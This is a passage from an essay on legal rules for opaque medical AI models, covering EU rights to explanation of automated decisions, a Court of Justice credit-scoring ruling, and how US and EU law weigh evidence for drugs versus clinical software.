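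A doctor who weighs a model's advice and discusses it with her patient isn't leaving the decision to software. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainability treat any use of an opaque model as an automated decision. But a hospital can't avoid Article 22's limits on automated decisions just by having someone click "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A triage score that nurses always follow might count for the same reason.

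When Article 22 does apply, people are also entitled under Article 15 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, which of her personal data had been used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

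Even an opaque model can provide some of this. A hospital could rerun a triage model with a different age or pulse and tell the patient whether his place in the queue would have changed. That might help him spot an error in his record. But the Court also asked for the principles "actually applied", and a few reruns might not reveal them. If the model depended on a combination of ten facts, changing one fact at a time could miss that combination.

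### Whether the law treats drugs and software alike

American law lets a company sell a drug or an opaque model that it cannot explain, but it generally demands stronger evidence of benefit for the drug. For software, both American and European rules put more weight on telling clinicians about the data and the limits of the tests.

This extra information reflects a real difference in risk, because a model is more likely than a drug to fail in a new hospital. Many clinicians also want it. Desmoulin drew on 15 interviews with cancer professionals and on forms that seven neurologists filled in after trying a prototype. The participants cared much more about a model's training data and validation than about its internal logic. They were all involved in AI projects, so other doctors may feel differently.

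The exemption in the Cures Act is harder to defend. It makes sense for a program that matches patients to published guidelines, because the guidelines have their own evidence, but less sense for a model that developers fitted to old records, even if anyone can read it. A readable model can contain a rule like the one about asthma, and a busy clinician may not notice. Drug companies get no such exemption, and encainide killed people even though it had a clear rationale that any cardiologist could review.

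Accepting weaker evidence for devices is reasonable when someone can check an output before acting on it, as when a biopsy follows a flagged mammogram. Developers also change software often, so a long trial might test a version that no one uses any more. Neither reason justifies weaker evidence for a model that recommends irreversible surgery when no other test can confirm its advice. For the man considering surgery, a wrong recommendation could be at least as dangerous as a wrong prescription. The FDA could class such a model as high-risk and demand a trial, but the law gives it more freedom to accept weaker evidence than it has with drugs.
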